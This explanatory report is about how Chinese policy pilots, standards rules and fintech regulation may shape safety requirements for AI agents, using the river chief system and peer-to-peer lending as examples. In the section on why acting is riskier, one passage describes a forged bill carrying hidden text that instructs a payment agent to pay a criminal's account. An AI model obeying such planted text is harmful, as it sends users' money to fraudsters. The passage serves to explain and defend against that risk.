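# How Chinese pilot and demonstration programs shape safety norms for AI agents

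## How Chinese pilots work and what a safety norm for an AI agent is

In Chinese policymaking, a pilot is an officially approved trial of a policy or technology in chosen places or firms, meant to inform wider rules. Chinese governments have run pilots for decades, in fields from land reform to water management, and in 2026 several of them began programs for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by using software tools, accounts or machines, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Few national rules mention agents by name so far, so the pilots may shape the rules that later bind developers nationwide. A safety requirement is a stated duty meant to prevent or limit harm. Requirements set in the pilots could become part of national rules, or they could be dropped before then.

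In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls the general pattern "experimentation under hierarchy." Local governments try out policies, and the central government permits the trials and turns selected ones into national policy.

### One policy from trial to law

The river chief system went through every stage of this process. In 2007, polluted rivers set off a bloom of blue-green algae in Lake Tai, which supplies drinking water to Wuxi, a city in the eastern province of Jiangsu. The outbreak left more than two million people without drinkable water for a week, according to Asia Society's *Water Warriors*. Many departments shared management of the rivers, so it was hard to hold any one of them responsible. Wuxi's leaders responded with a trial rule that made named officials, the river chiefs, responsible for the water in 64 river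 sections and included the water readings in their performance reviews. Penalties included fines and lost promotions, according to *The Rise and Transfer of the River Chief System* (Dolowitz, 2024). Anyone who filed an inaccurate report could also be punished, at least in principle.

Jiangsu's provincial government began promoting the system along the lake's main tributaries in 2008. After several evaluations, it ordered every city in the province to appoint river chiefs in 2012. Other provinces copied the idea. The central government did not get involved until 2014, when the Ministry of Water Resources issued guidance that drew on the local experience. The ministry launched its own pilots in 2015, according to The Water Network's *A System to Better Protect Water Bodies*. In late 2016, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the whole country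 to adopt river chiefs by 2018. The system had already reached 25 provinces beyond Jiangsu when they gave the order.

In June 2017 the national legislature wrote river chiefs into the Water Pollution Prevention and Control Law. Zheng (2017), in *Water law approved with 'chief' system*, quotes a legislative official, Tong Weidong, who claimed only partial success for the approach: "The new system has worked in some areas." Enviliance's *China Promulgates "Ecological Environment Code"* explains that a new environmental code replaced the water law on August 15, 2026. Article 19 of the code, which the National People's Congress published as *中华人民共和国生态环境法典* (2026), still requires river chiefs at province, city, county and township level. The national order came nine years after the Wuxi trial, and the duty took effect as law more than ten years after the trial.

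The trial's measures strongly affected what officials later did. River chiefs were responsible for specific water readings, and Dolowitz reports that some worked on the listed pollutants and neglected other duties, including flood control and public participation. The share of rivers in the top three quality grades rose to more than 89 percent, according to the environment ministry's 2023 figures. But other national water campaigns ran over the same years, and most of the literature Dolowitz reviewed was favorable to the system, so nobody can credit the whole gain to river chiefs.

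The Wuxi trial also differed in purpose from most agent pilots. It began as a response to a harm, and its aim was protection. An agent pilot usually begins with a product that officials hope to see widely used, so they have to weigh safety requirements against their wish for quick adoption.

### Pilots, demonstration projects and sandboxes

Chinese officials attach several labels to their trials, and the labels carry different expectations.

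- A pilot tries something out to inform wider rules. Example: Wuxi's river chiefs in 2007.
- A demonstration project is an officially selected example that others should copy, and officials usually choose it because they expect it to succeed. Example: the 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" that the government plans to select under its program for AI in factories, which appears in English in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing"* (CSET is a research center at Georgetown University).
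- A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for named products within set limits and supervises the result. Example: the central bank's trials of financial technology products, which began in Beijing in 2019.

The government can learn what to avoid from a failed pilot, but a failed demonstration project mostly embarrasses the officials who picked it, so they have little reason to publicize its accidents. In a sandbox, someone must eventually decide whether the product may be sold under ordinary rules, and that decision is a natural time for a safety check.

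In practice, pilots and demonstrations overlap. On May 8, 2026, three government bodies issued the national policy document on AI agents (the Implementation Opinions). One clause, in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for pilots in important industries "to create leading demonstration projects." Organizers who start a trial to produce an example for others to follow have partly decided its result in advance. A program's name is therefore weak evidence of how much testing it does.

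### Who runs the trials and who writes the rules

Three central bodies jointly issued the Implementation Opinions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and cybersecurity. It also sets ground rules for other parts of the state, such as the guide to government use of AI models that appears in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the country's development plans and steers large investments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates manufacturers, telecoms operators and the software industry, and is also responsible for making those industries grow.

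The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) regulates product quality and competition and protects consumers. It also includes the Standardization Administration, which issues voluntary national standards. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, brings together specialists from companies, research institutes and government agencies to draft many of the standards on digital security.

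Local governments do most of the practical work in a pilot, including picking the districts, recruiting the firms, paying the subsidies and supervising what happens. Their leaders' promotions have traditionally depended largely on economic growth, which is why, in Dolowitz's account, younger river chiefs still gave growth targets more weight than environmental ones. A city that hosts an agent program is therefore often both its promoter and its first supervisor.

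### Which standards bind

Chinese regulators put much of the technical safety detail into standards, most of which are voluntary. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) sets out the ranks of standards. These ranks do not include guidance documents, which are a separate class of technical publication.

| Rank | Usual code | Who issues it | Does it bind? |
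|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council or a body it authorizes, on drafts that ministries organize | Yes |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | The Standardization Administration | Only where a law or contract requires it |
| Guidance document | GB/Z | The Standardization Administration | No |
| Industry standard | Varies by sector | A national ministry | As for GB/T |
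| Local standard | DB | A province, or a city with the province's approval | As for GB/T |
| Group standard | T/ | An industry association or alliance | Only those who agree to it |
| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A company | The company that declares it |

Only mandatory standards, the top rank, can by themselves keep an unsafe product off the market. Article 25 of the law forbids making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails one. Article 10 provides for mandatory standards where they are needed to protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or for basic economic and social management. Software that spends people's money could plausibly meet that test. No lower-ranked standard may set weaker technical requirements than a mandatory one.

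Voluntary standards still have some force. Companies must announce which standards they follow, and under Article 36 a company is liable under civil law if its product falls short of the standard it announced. A government purchaser can also write a recommended standard into a contract. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes such texts as "soft law" that helps businesses judge where regulation is heading. A safety norm is therefore broader than a binding rule. It is a safety requirement that regulators, customers or peers generally expect developers and users to meet, whether because of law, a standard or custom. A requirement in a published standard is not yet a norm if nobody follows it or asks about it.

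### Why acting is riskier than answering

The Implementation Opinions officially define agents, in wording that Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) translates as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution." Execution separates agents from earlier chatbots. Chinese usage has not fully settled. Some writers use *daili*, which suggests a representative acting for someone, and others use *zhinengti*, "intelligent entity," which stresses the system's independence.

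Paying a bill, one of the everyday uses that the three bodies want to promote, shows the difference between a chatbot and an agent. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to pay her electricity bill, and it gives her the wrong account number. She still has to make the payment herself, so she may notice the mistake when she opens her banking app. An agent opens her email, finds the bill, reads the amount, logs in to the payment service and sends the money. If it misreads a decimal point, or pays twice because the first confirmation loaded slowly, the money has left before she sees anything. A criminal could also send her a false bill with hidden text that instructs the agent to pay a different account. The agent may also be able to use the same access to pay for other things.

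The CAC pointed to the same two properties, high autonomy and high permissions, when it explained the new policy. Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) lists the dangers the CAC named: privacy leaks, unauthorized operations and malfunctioning behavior. Six safety requirements address these dangers, and most closely resemble ordinary practices in banking and computer security.

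- Limited permissions: the agent gets only the access that the task needs. It may pay the electricity company up to a monthly ceiling, and nobody else.
- User confirmation: the agent shows the payee and the amount, and waits for the user's approval before it sends money.
- Logs: the system keeps a record of what the agent read, decided and did, so that the user, the bank or an investigator can trace a wrong payment.
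- Interruption: the user or the operator can halt the agent in the middle of a task and, where possible, reverse what it has done.
- Isolation: the agent works in a closed-off part of the device or network, so that a hijacked agent cannot reach other files and accounts. Engineers call such a space a sandbox as well, though it has nothing to do with the regulatory kind.
- Incident reporting: the company tells a regulator about serious failures, so that other firms can fix the same fault.

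Each requirement has drawbacks. Confirmation slows the agent down, and a user who must approve twenty small steps will soon approve them without reading. Logs of everything an agent sees can become a privacy risk. A vague requirement also means little. "User confirmation" could mean one click when the user installs the agent or a separate approval for each payment, and only the separate approval would stop the false bill. Pilot organizers are well placed to find out which version works if they check the results.

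### Five questions for any program

Asking the same questions about each pilot makes it possible to compare a financial trial with a test road for driverless cars or a city program for agents.

1. Did the organizers require safety measures for entry?
2. Did anyone measure safety during the trial, for example by counting wrong payments as well as users?
3. Did a supervisor have the power to stop the trial or remove a product from it?
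4. Did anyone check the safety results at exit, before the trial ended or grew?
5. Did the requirement pass into binding national rules, meaning a law, a regulation or a mandatory national standard?

Wuxi's river chief system does well on most of these. The duty to protect the water applied from the start, officials took regular readings, the province evaluated the results before making the system compulsory, and the legislature turned it into law. The power to stop is harder to find. Wuxi could punish a failing river chief, but that is different from halting a dangerous product.

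Safety counts as embedded when organizers build a requirement into the trial, someone checks it there, and it then appears in a binding national rule. It counts as added later when the trial ran without the requirement and regulators imposed it afterwards, perhaps because people had lost money or been hurt. It counts as neglected when the technology spread beyond the trial but no binding rule includes the requirement. A voluntary standard falls between embedding and neglect. If most developers follow it, a norm exists, but a company that wants to save money can ignore it more easily than a law.

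A rule on activity logs might appear first in a city's pilot and then in a national standard because the ministry learned from the city, or because one committee drafted both. The order of events alone cannot show which happened. Better evidence is a document that links the pilot to the standard, or a change in the rule that matches a finding from the pilot. Missing results are also hard to interpret, since a regulator may check a product when it leaves a pilot and never publish what it found. The river chief system took nine years to go from one city to a national order, and most agent programs began in 2026, so it is too early for a final answer on whether they lead to binding national rules.

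## What research on Chinese pilots predicts for safety

Wuxi made river chiefs responsible for protecting its waters, and that duty later became part of national law. Research on other Chinese pilots gives reason to doubt that this happens often. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann found that the success of experimental programs across the main areas of economic reform depended heavily on who stood to gain. Large trials stimulated learning and growth in sectors where political elites could benefit from supporting new private and international business. The trials largely failed to supply social goods, which benefit the public widely but earn little for whoever provides them. Heilmann argued that supplying such goods requires both active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government.

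### Which parts of agent safety pay for themselves

Companies have commercial reasons to fix agent errors that customers can see. If a payment agent sends money to the wrong account, the company behind it will get complaints and lose customers. But a user may never learn that an agent copied her emails to an outside server. A hijacked agent can send fraudulent messages to strangers, who never bought the product and so can't punish its maker by switching to another. A failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand tasks may not appear until the company has already won its market. In all these cases, the company pays for prevention now, and other people get most of the benefit. Incident reporting may be the hardest requirement to get from a company acting alone, because reporting a fault embarrasses the company and helps its competitors avoid the same problem.

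Officials face a similar imbalance, because a mayor can show visitors a building full of new agent companies but not a data leak that was prevented. Residents could put some pressure on officials if they had access to activity logs, somewhere to complain and news of failures in other cities. A city also cannot enforce much by itself, since a company can sell the same software elsewhere. If Heilmann's finding holds for agents, local trials will probably do fairly well at removing visible errors that put customers off. They will probably be bad at preventing harms that are hidden, rare or fall on outsiders, unless the central government insists on it.

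Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, warned against generalizing from one policy area to another. Under the same political system, he saw a strong capacity to learn in foreign trade but persistent blockages in the fight against corruption.

Health care is a partial counterexample to the pessimistic prediction. The central government piloted a rural health insurance program, the New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme, for about ten years from the early 2000s. In *How are policy pilots managed?*, Song and Li (2023) traced its history through about 200 news reports, academic papers and government documents, and interviews with 16 people. They found that the state used four strategies at different points: it tried out varied designs, refined them, extended the scheme to more places and made it permanent policy. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees were government officials, so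 the account may lean toward the organizers' view. Still, a social good did go from trial to policy under a decade of central management. In *What determines the success or failure of policy experiments?*, Yang and Yang studied later rounds of county reforms meant to strengthen primary care, only some of which expanded successfully.

Song and Li explain the choice of strategy by whether officials know which means will achieve the goal and whether the new policy fits the systems already in place. When the means are unclear, officials tend to refine a policy that fits and try out many versions of one that fits poorly.

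Banks already cap transfers and ask customers to confirm them, so a spending limit for payment agents fits existing practice, and officials mainly need to find the right level. It is much less clear who should be responsible for a bad contract negotiated by two companies' agents, and existing rules offer less guidance. Under Song and Li's framework, the spending limit should become a permanent rule well before the question of responsibility for contracts is settled.

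The timing of national rules may also depend on events outside the pilot. From the mid-1980s, Chinese officials tried to reform state-owned companies together with the welfare and administrative systems around them. Those trials stalled early, and many looked like failures, but according to Heilmann (2009), officials learned from them what reform would cost, where the risks lay and what to avoid. The big decisions came in bursts in 1992–93, 1997–98 and 2001–02, when the Soviet collapse, the Asian financial crisis and negotiations to join the World Trade Organization pushed leaders to act. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) also credits a succession of experiments with helping reformers get past powerful opponents in the state sector. Engineers and local regulators in a pilot for AI agents might similarly learn which confirmation screen stops fraud years before a large theft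 leads the central government to require it.

### The central government now writes first

In Heilmann's original model, local officials took much of the initiative. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* goes further, pointing to farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials who began important reforms without central approval, and sometimes despite explicit bans. Since Xi Jinping took over the leadership in 2012, local initiative has often not come first.

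Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe a process of "nationwide coordinated work" in industrial innovation under Xi. The central authorities publish a document on a reform, which signals to local governments that they may write their own policies in the same direction. The local governments then report on their experience, and the center amends its rules. The Implementation Opinions on agents look like the first step of such a cycle, since they set out national aims and call for pilots. If the cycle works as Tsai and Lin describe, the center can address safety in the initial document and again after local governments report back, but the second opportunity would be lost if local officials reported only adoption figures.

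A much larger study supports the idea that central wording now matters more. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced 115,679 policy keywords through 3.7 million documents issued from 2004 to 2020. Over the whole period, local governments originated about 80 percent of new policy ideas, and the central government eventually took up nearly a quarter of those. After 2013, the top-down share of the policies that localities carried out rose by about 30 percent, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

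Officials had a career incentive to copy. Before 2013, those who innovated one standard deviation more than their peers had promotion prospects about 8 percent better. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one. Luo and colleagues think the change hurt the economy, because central industrial policies matched local conditions less well. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not cover their costs.

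Copying would spread a precise safety clause quickly. If a central document required separate user approval for every payment above a stated amount, hundreds of cities might repeat it within months, including cities whose officials had never thought about the issue. But a city can copy a vague sentence about "strengthening safety management" and change nothing. Few local officials would then have much reason to write a stricter version, since original work no longer helps their careers as it once did.

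*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (Heffer and Schubert, 2023) disputes the view that Xi's centralization has paralyzed local trials. Heffer and Schubert examined the opening passages of official regulations from ten cities between 2010 and 2019 and found that a growing share authorized, called for or built on local experiments. They also studied efforts to attract foreign investment in two southern cities, Foshan and Ganzhou. In their account, Chinese officials were once allowed to experiment, were later rewarded for it, and now face punishment if they refuse. Officials also risk punishment if an experiment misses its targets or crosses an unclear political line.

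These findings conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Luo and colleagues measured where policy ideas came from and how closely localities copied them, while Heffer and Schubert counted regulations that referred to experiments. A city can start more experiments because Beijing demands them and still put less of its own thinking into each one. The Economist's *China has a celebrated history of policy experiments* (2022) quotes Heilmann describing experimentation under Xi as "forced and feigned."

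Officials under this kind of pressure face risks from both starting late and failing visibly, and neither risk encourages them to run a long safety test before launch. An official who must report success by the end of the year may also prefer not to look closely at an agent's mistakes. But the effect of the pressure depends on what superiors demand. If they demanded a low rate of wrong payments, local officials would work on reducing wrong payments, much as river chiefs worked on the pollutants in their performance reviews.

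Formal procedures may help as well. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Institutionalized trial and error*, studied China's rural reform experimental zones, which date from 1987. In the early years, places often won the status through personal contacts. Huaihua, in Hunan province, became a zone in November 1990 after its officials lobbied a visiting state councilor that April. From 2010 the agriculture ministry introduced a common procedure for choosing, supervising and evaluating the zones, and officials from more than 20 central government bodies met regularly to set the tasks. Between 2010 and 2019 the zones launched 226 projects, and 144 of them (64 percent) directly affected national or provincial legislation.

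That rate is high, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a trial requirement to become law. But the rural zones had a permanent office and four levels of supervision, and a city's agent program may have neither. A formal evaluation at the end of a trial also provides an opportunity to consider safety but doesn't guarantee it much attention, since an evaluator can follow the full procedure and count only new users.

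### What a small trial can catch

The best argument for pilots is that if a new policy is a mistake, it is better to make it in one city than in the whole country. Song and Li describe this as testing "risky innovations at a confined scale," and note that many researchers value pilots because they allow early evaluation without major harm. Shaoda Wang, an economist at the University of Chicago, has published some of the most damaging evidence about how China chooses its pilot sites, but he told The Economist that piloting is a "huge improvement" on carrying out every central policy without a trial.

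Chinese leaders do drop policies after trials. Wang and David Yang of Harvard found that 46 percent of the policies in their study never went national. Most failed experiments quietly stop expanding, and the government explicitly cancels very few. This may spare officials embarrassment and make bad ideas easier to abandon, but it also means a city considering a product may never hear why another city stopped using it.

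How well this argument applies to agents depends on how much of their activity the pilot confines. A driverless car in a pilot stays on its approved test road, but a payment agent that a city promotes to local shops may send money to suppliers in other provinces, and its maker may already offer the same software nationwide. The city can withdraw its subsidy and end the program in a day, but it cannot recall stolen data and may not recover money that has passed through several accounts. A pilot limits harm only if someone notices a failure in time and has the power to stop the agent.

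A pilot's small size also limits what anyone can learn from it. For example, if a city ran a payment agent 300 times without a serious incident, officials might conclude that the agent is safe even though its failure rate could still be fairly high.

To find out how high, suppose that the agent has the same chance *p* of a serious incident on every run, and that one run does not affect another. The chance of a clean run is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

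(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

For any trial without incidents, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here it is 3/300, again 1 percent. If people then use the agent a million times, the clean trial is consistent with up to 10,000 serious incidents. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

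Showing that serious incidents happen in fewer than one in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without one, and even that rate would allow up to 100 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles real use. Officials would learn little about forged invoices from 300 payments to the same electricity company, and criminals may only start to study an agent once enough people use it. A small pilot is attractive mainly because it exposes few people to harm, but with so few users it can easily miss a rare failure. It is better suited to finding common faults, such as a confirmation screen that confuses one user in five.

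### Where pilots take place and how officials treat them

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) is the broadest statistical study of these trials. It finds that most experiments since 1980 took place in unusually favorable sites, that local politicians made efforts during the trials that they did not repeat when the policies went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for either fact when it judged the results. The detailed figures that follow come from an earlier version (Wang and Yang, 2021), which has the same main findings, and may differ somewhat from the final estimates.

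The two economists collected 19,812 government documents that mentioned pilots or experimental zones and grouped them into 633 experiments run by 98 central ministries and commissions between 1980 and 2020. For each experiment, they compared income per person in the chosen places and in those left out, in the year before the experiment began. When a province had chosen certain counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province, so that the gap between rich and poor provinces could not have produced the result by itself.

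In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the chosen sites were richer on average than other places. Choosing sites that are richer or better run is called positive selection, and it makes results look better than they would elsewhere. Some of the gaps could have arisen by chance, but in about half of all experiments the researchers could reject, at the 10 percent significance level, the hypothesis that the sites were representative. The NDRC's own guidance says pilot sites should be "fairly representative."

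The carbon trading trials that began in 2011 show the pattern. Organizers chose five cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and the provinces of Guangdong and Hubei, all among the most developed places in China. The policy went national in 2021 without a second round of trial sites.

Wang and Yang considered several innocent explanations for why officials choose good sites for policy experiments. Selection was slightly stronger in simpler experiments than in complicated ones, so complicated policies' need for capable governments does not seem to explain it. Selection was also stronger where the central government had not announced a national timetable in advance, which is where it had the most to learn. This counts against the(explanation that officials only want a smooth start for policies they have already decided to adopt. Selection was stronger in market supervision than in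 agriculture, which is worrying for agents because much of their safety will depend on market regulators.

Politics accounts for nearly half of the positive selection. Local leaders with a better chance of promotion joined more experiments. Ministries assigned 28.8 percent more experiments to a province when the minister had previously worked there full-time. Places with recent social or political unrest were less likely to become sites, probably because the central government wanted to avoid trouble. This last preference is a drawback for safety tests, because a test in a place with angry residents and weak administration might reveal problems that a test in a calm, wealthy district would not.

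Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 percent increase in a local politician's probability of promotion, with no comparable gain for taking part in a failed one. The experiments may not have caused the difference, since able politicians may both run better experiments and win more promotions. But ambitious officials can still see the pattern. In an agent pilot, an official hoping for promotion might help decide whether a wrong payment counts as a serious incident or a minor technical fault.

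Officials also spent more on the policies they were testing. Wang and Yang compared changes in the relevant part of a county's budget with changes in the rest of that budget and in the same categories in other counties. An additional experiment raised local spending in its policy area by more than 5 percent. The increase was larger where leaders had stronger career incentives. When a policy later went national, counties that had not taken part in the trial showed no such increase.

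A city testing agents could likewise pay for extra staff to watch transactions and answer complaints. The staff might catch mistaken transactions before the agent completes them. If many other cities then adopt the agent without the staff, their system will be less safe than the one tested, even though the software is the same.

Experienced officials in Beijing might know all this and discount the results. To check, Wang and Yang looked for lucky events that could boost a county's fortunes without improving the policy. One was a windfall from selling land for development. Low interest rates raise demand for land, and counties with flatter, more buildable land gain more from it. Neither the slope of the ground nor the national interest rate has anything to do with whether, for example, a new licensing system works. Yet doubling a county's land revenue in this way made the policy 2.9 percentage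 points more likely to go national, which suggests that the central government was not judging the policy alone.

A change of local leader had a similar effect. When the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. Policies tested in unusually rich places were also more likely to go national, though this last result is only a correlation.

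Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller in places that adopted it after the trial than in the trial sites. Counties that resembled the trial sites gained the most from national adoption.

One of the experiments shows how wider testing can correct the error. Between 2003 and 2013, provinces took direct control of more than 1,100 counties that had previously answered to a city-level government, hoping this would help them grow. The first counties were rich for their provinces, and richer counties did benefit. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, whose economies did worse after the change. Wang and Yang calculate that the reform's gains and losses would have canceled out across the whole country. If the government had stopped testing after the first two years, the results would have made the reform look much better than it was. The experiment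 ended in 2015, and the government did not extend the reform nationwide.

This study covers only experiments that the central government formally endorsed, so it excludes programs that a single city runs on its own. Its data end in 2020, before today's kind of AI agent existed. Its main outcome was economic growth, so the 74 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how much more often an agent will fail outside its pilot city. The incentives behind the figure may still apply to agent pilots.

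### From a pilot's incident rate to a national one

A second invented example shows what positive selection could do to a safety statistic. Suppose that an agent causes 100 incidents per million tasks in the pilot cities, where firms have good technical staff and banks check unusual payments quickly. In other places, with fewer specialists and older systems, it causes 400 per million. The pilot cities account for a quarter of national use. The national rate is the average of the two, weighted by use:

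(0.25 × 100) + (0.75 × 400) = 25 + 300 = 325 incidents per million tasks.

The true national rate is more than three times the rate in the pilot. Even if nobody falsified a figure, a regulator that had decided to approve any agent with fewer than 200 incidents per million would approve this one based on the pilot, although its national rate is above that limit.

Extra effort during the trial would make the error slightly larger. If the pilot cities' rate doubled from 100 to 200 after the extra staff left, the national rate would rise to 350. Most of the error in this example comes from untested places.

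The bias may sometimes run the other way. Rich cities have more money to steal, so criminals may attack agents there first. Rich cities may also be better at finding incidents. If the other places in the example detected only one incident in four and the pilot cities detected all of theirs, both would report 100 per million, and the agent would seem equally safe everywhere. A regulator comparing cities therefore needs to know how thoroughly each one looks for incidents.

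Poor site selection does the most damage when policymakers ignore it. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) compared ways of choosing trial sites so that the results apply elsewhere, using a numerical experiment on a program for migrants. When organizers picked the sites where they expected the largest benefits, policymakers who took the results at face value did very badly. Those who fully accounted for the selection lost less, because some of the favorable sites still provided useful information. Choosing sites at random also worked poorly when policymakers applied the results without adjustment. So choosing cities at random would not be enough for trials of AI agents. Regulators would do better to include some places they expect to be difficult and to keep each place's results separate.

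Starting with strong sites can also make sense when the central government wants to find a workable method as well as measure an average effect. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) discusses such a case, a trial of farm catastrophe insurance in which the central government set the aim and left local governments to decide many of the details, including how to introduce the insurance to farmers. Similarly, in an agent pilot at a well-run hospital, staff could work out which actions need a doctor's approval, and their design may be useful to other hospitals. But officials could learn little from that hospital's incident rate about a rural clinic, where one doctor might have to approve everything.

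Shen (2025), in *Governing policy experiments in Chinese cities*, compared cities that had similar goals and starting conditions and took part in the same central climate programs, and found that they had different results in cutting carbon emissions. After adjusting an AI agent's trial results for local income, a regulator would still have to ask who ran the trial and how seriously they took it.

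Some pilots have purposes that make such questions unwelcome. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2023) describes research on central officials' use of experiments to show that a policy is correct. Song and Li cite work on pilots that served mainly to speed up a policy's introduction.

Economists could apply Wang and Yang's methods to China's AI pilot zones, which are cities the central government has named to develop and try out AI. They could compare the change in growth, patents or company profits after a city joined with the change in similar cities outside the program. A larger rise in the pilot cities would show that the zones had helped their economies, but data leaks could have risen too.

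To learn about safety, the researchers would need an outcome such as wrong payments per million agent tasks. Every city would have to define an incident the same way and also count the tasks, since a busy city can have more incidents even if its agents are safer. Cities outside the program would have to keep the same records, starting before the pilot. Regulators could require all of this at modest cost at the start of a trial, but nobody can count unrecorded incidents after it ends.

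## The record in financial technology: online lending and the central bank's sandbox

Chinese officials let peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match savers with borrowers, spread nationwide for years before they set national rules. The industry's collapse left savers owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion). In December 2019, with the collapse well under way, the central bank took nearly the opposite approach to new financial products by opening a regulatory sandbox, in which licensed institutions publicly describe each product's risks and promise a way to withdraw it. Both cases are relevant to AI agents that make payments, because such agents can also lose customers' money through software errors or fraud.

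### How online lending grew and collapsed

In principle, a peer-to-peer platform only introduced lenders to borrowers. A saver might lend 10,000 yuan through a website to a shopkeeper whom banks had turned away, and earn more interest than a deposit paid. The website earned a fee, and the saver took the loss if the shopkeeper did not repay. From 2013 to 2018, Chinese platforms handled more lending than those in the rest of the world combined, according to *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China*, a brief from HKUST IEMS, a research institute in Hong Kong.

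Normally conservative regulators at first welcomed internet finance and held back rules so as not to stifle it, according to Xu, Taylor and Ren in *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*. Asia Times reports that the number of platforms rose from about 800 in 2013 to 3,844 in 2015. From 2014 the premier's annual report to the legislature mentioned internet finance almost every year, but *Understanding China's fintech sector* finds that the tone gradually changed from praise to warnings about risk. By then, according to Xu and colleagues, the lenient approach had led to rampant Ponzi schemes.

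A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so it can look sound for years. Suppose a platform owes its lenders 110 million yuan this year but collects only 60 million from borrowers. If new lenders bring in 50 million, the platform can pay everyone on time. Its record shows rising volume and no missed payments, although it is 50 million yuan short. A supervisor who counted only users and loans would rate it a success.

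The banking regulator began to tighten supervision in 2015. In August 2016 it gave platforms 12 months to meet new national requirements, according to Asia Times. The rules barred platforms from pooling lenders' money or guaranteeing repayment, and required them to keep customers' funds at a bank. The rules also left much of the supervision to provincial governments, even though a platform in one province could take money from savers nationwide.

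Estimates of the number of platforms at the industry's peak range from about 5,000 to more than 6,000. Asia Times gives 5,970 in 2017, while *Understanding China's fintech sector* gives more than 6,000 in 2015. In August 2020 the banking regulator's chairman, Guo Shuqing, spoke of about 6,000, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*. That November the regulator's chief lawyer, Liu Fushou, put the peak at about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). Platforms needed no financial licence during most of the boom, so regulators probably had no complete register to count from. Some totals may also include firms that had already closed.

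*China's Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking* (Han, 2019) reported that outstanding peer-to-peer loans fell from 1.3 trillion yuan in June 2018 to 540.8 billion at the end of November 2019, when 456 platforms were still operating. The number of platforms fell to 29 in August 2020, according to Bloomberg's report, and to three in early November, according to Caixin's *China's 3-Year Crackdown Leaves Just 3 P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). None remained by the middle of that month. These counts do not distinguish frauds from platforms that repaid their lenders and closed.

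The shrinking loan total probably made the situation look better than it was, because when a platform failed, its loans apparently dropped out of the total whether or not anyone had repaid them. Guo put the unpaid debts from failed platforms at more than 800 billion yuan, which was more than all the loans on working platforms nine months earlier.

About 50 million people had lent money at the peak. The unpaid 800 billion yuan works out to 16,000 yuan for each of them, but those who withdrew their money in time lost nothing, so the average for those still owed money was higher. Police had recovered more than 80 billion yuan in assets by February 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). That is about a tenth of the unpaid sum, although police may have recovered some of the assets before Guo gave his estimate.

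### Why online lending was not a pilot

Online lending grew because regulators tolerated it. They did not choose trial cities, set conditions for entry or fix a date for judging the results. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence about formal pilots and cannot show that a pilot would have prevented the losses. A trial in three cities might have exposed the Ponzi schemes early, or it might have looked like a success as long as new savers kept putting money in.

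The losses also don't measure the harm caused by the absence of early rules. Some borrowers whom banks refuse will default under any rules. The crackdown may also have brought down platforms that could have survived, since savers who expect closures ask for their money back. HKUST IEMS says the market shrank as investors gradually lost confidence, and notes that peer-to-peer lending remains active in the United States.

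The online lending episode shows what can happen when almost anyone is allowed to offer a product that moves other people's money. Regulators issued national rules after thousands of firms had opened, so they had to bring existing businesses into compliance instead of deciding which ones could start. A regulator that wrote its first rules for payment agents after millions of people had installed them would have the same problem.

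### A sandbox for licensed firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox for finance in 2015 to let start-ups test business models with limited risk to consumers. Some Chinese officials doubted that the idea suited their country. In September 2017, Sun Guofeng, head of the central bank's finance research institute, said that sandboxes were useful where firms had little motivation to develop new technology. He argued that Chinese firms had plenty of motivation because the market was very large and profits came easily. Caixin's *Central Bank Official Calls for Space to Test Fintech* (2017) reports his view that the biggest problem was insufficient regulation.

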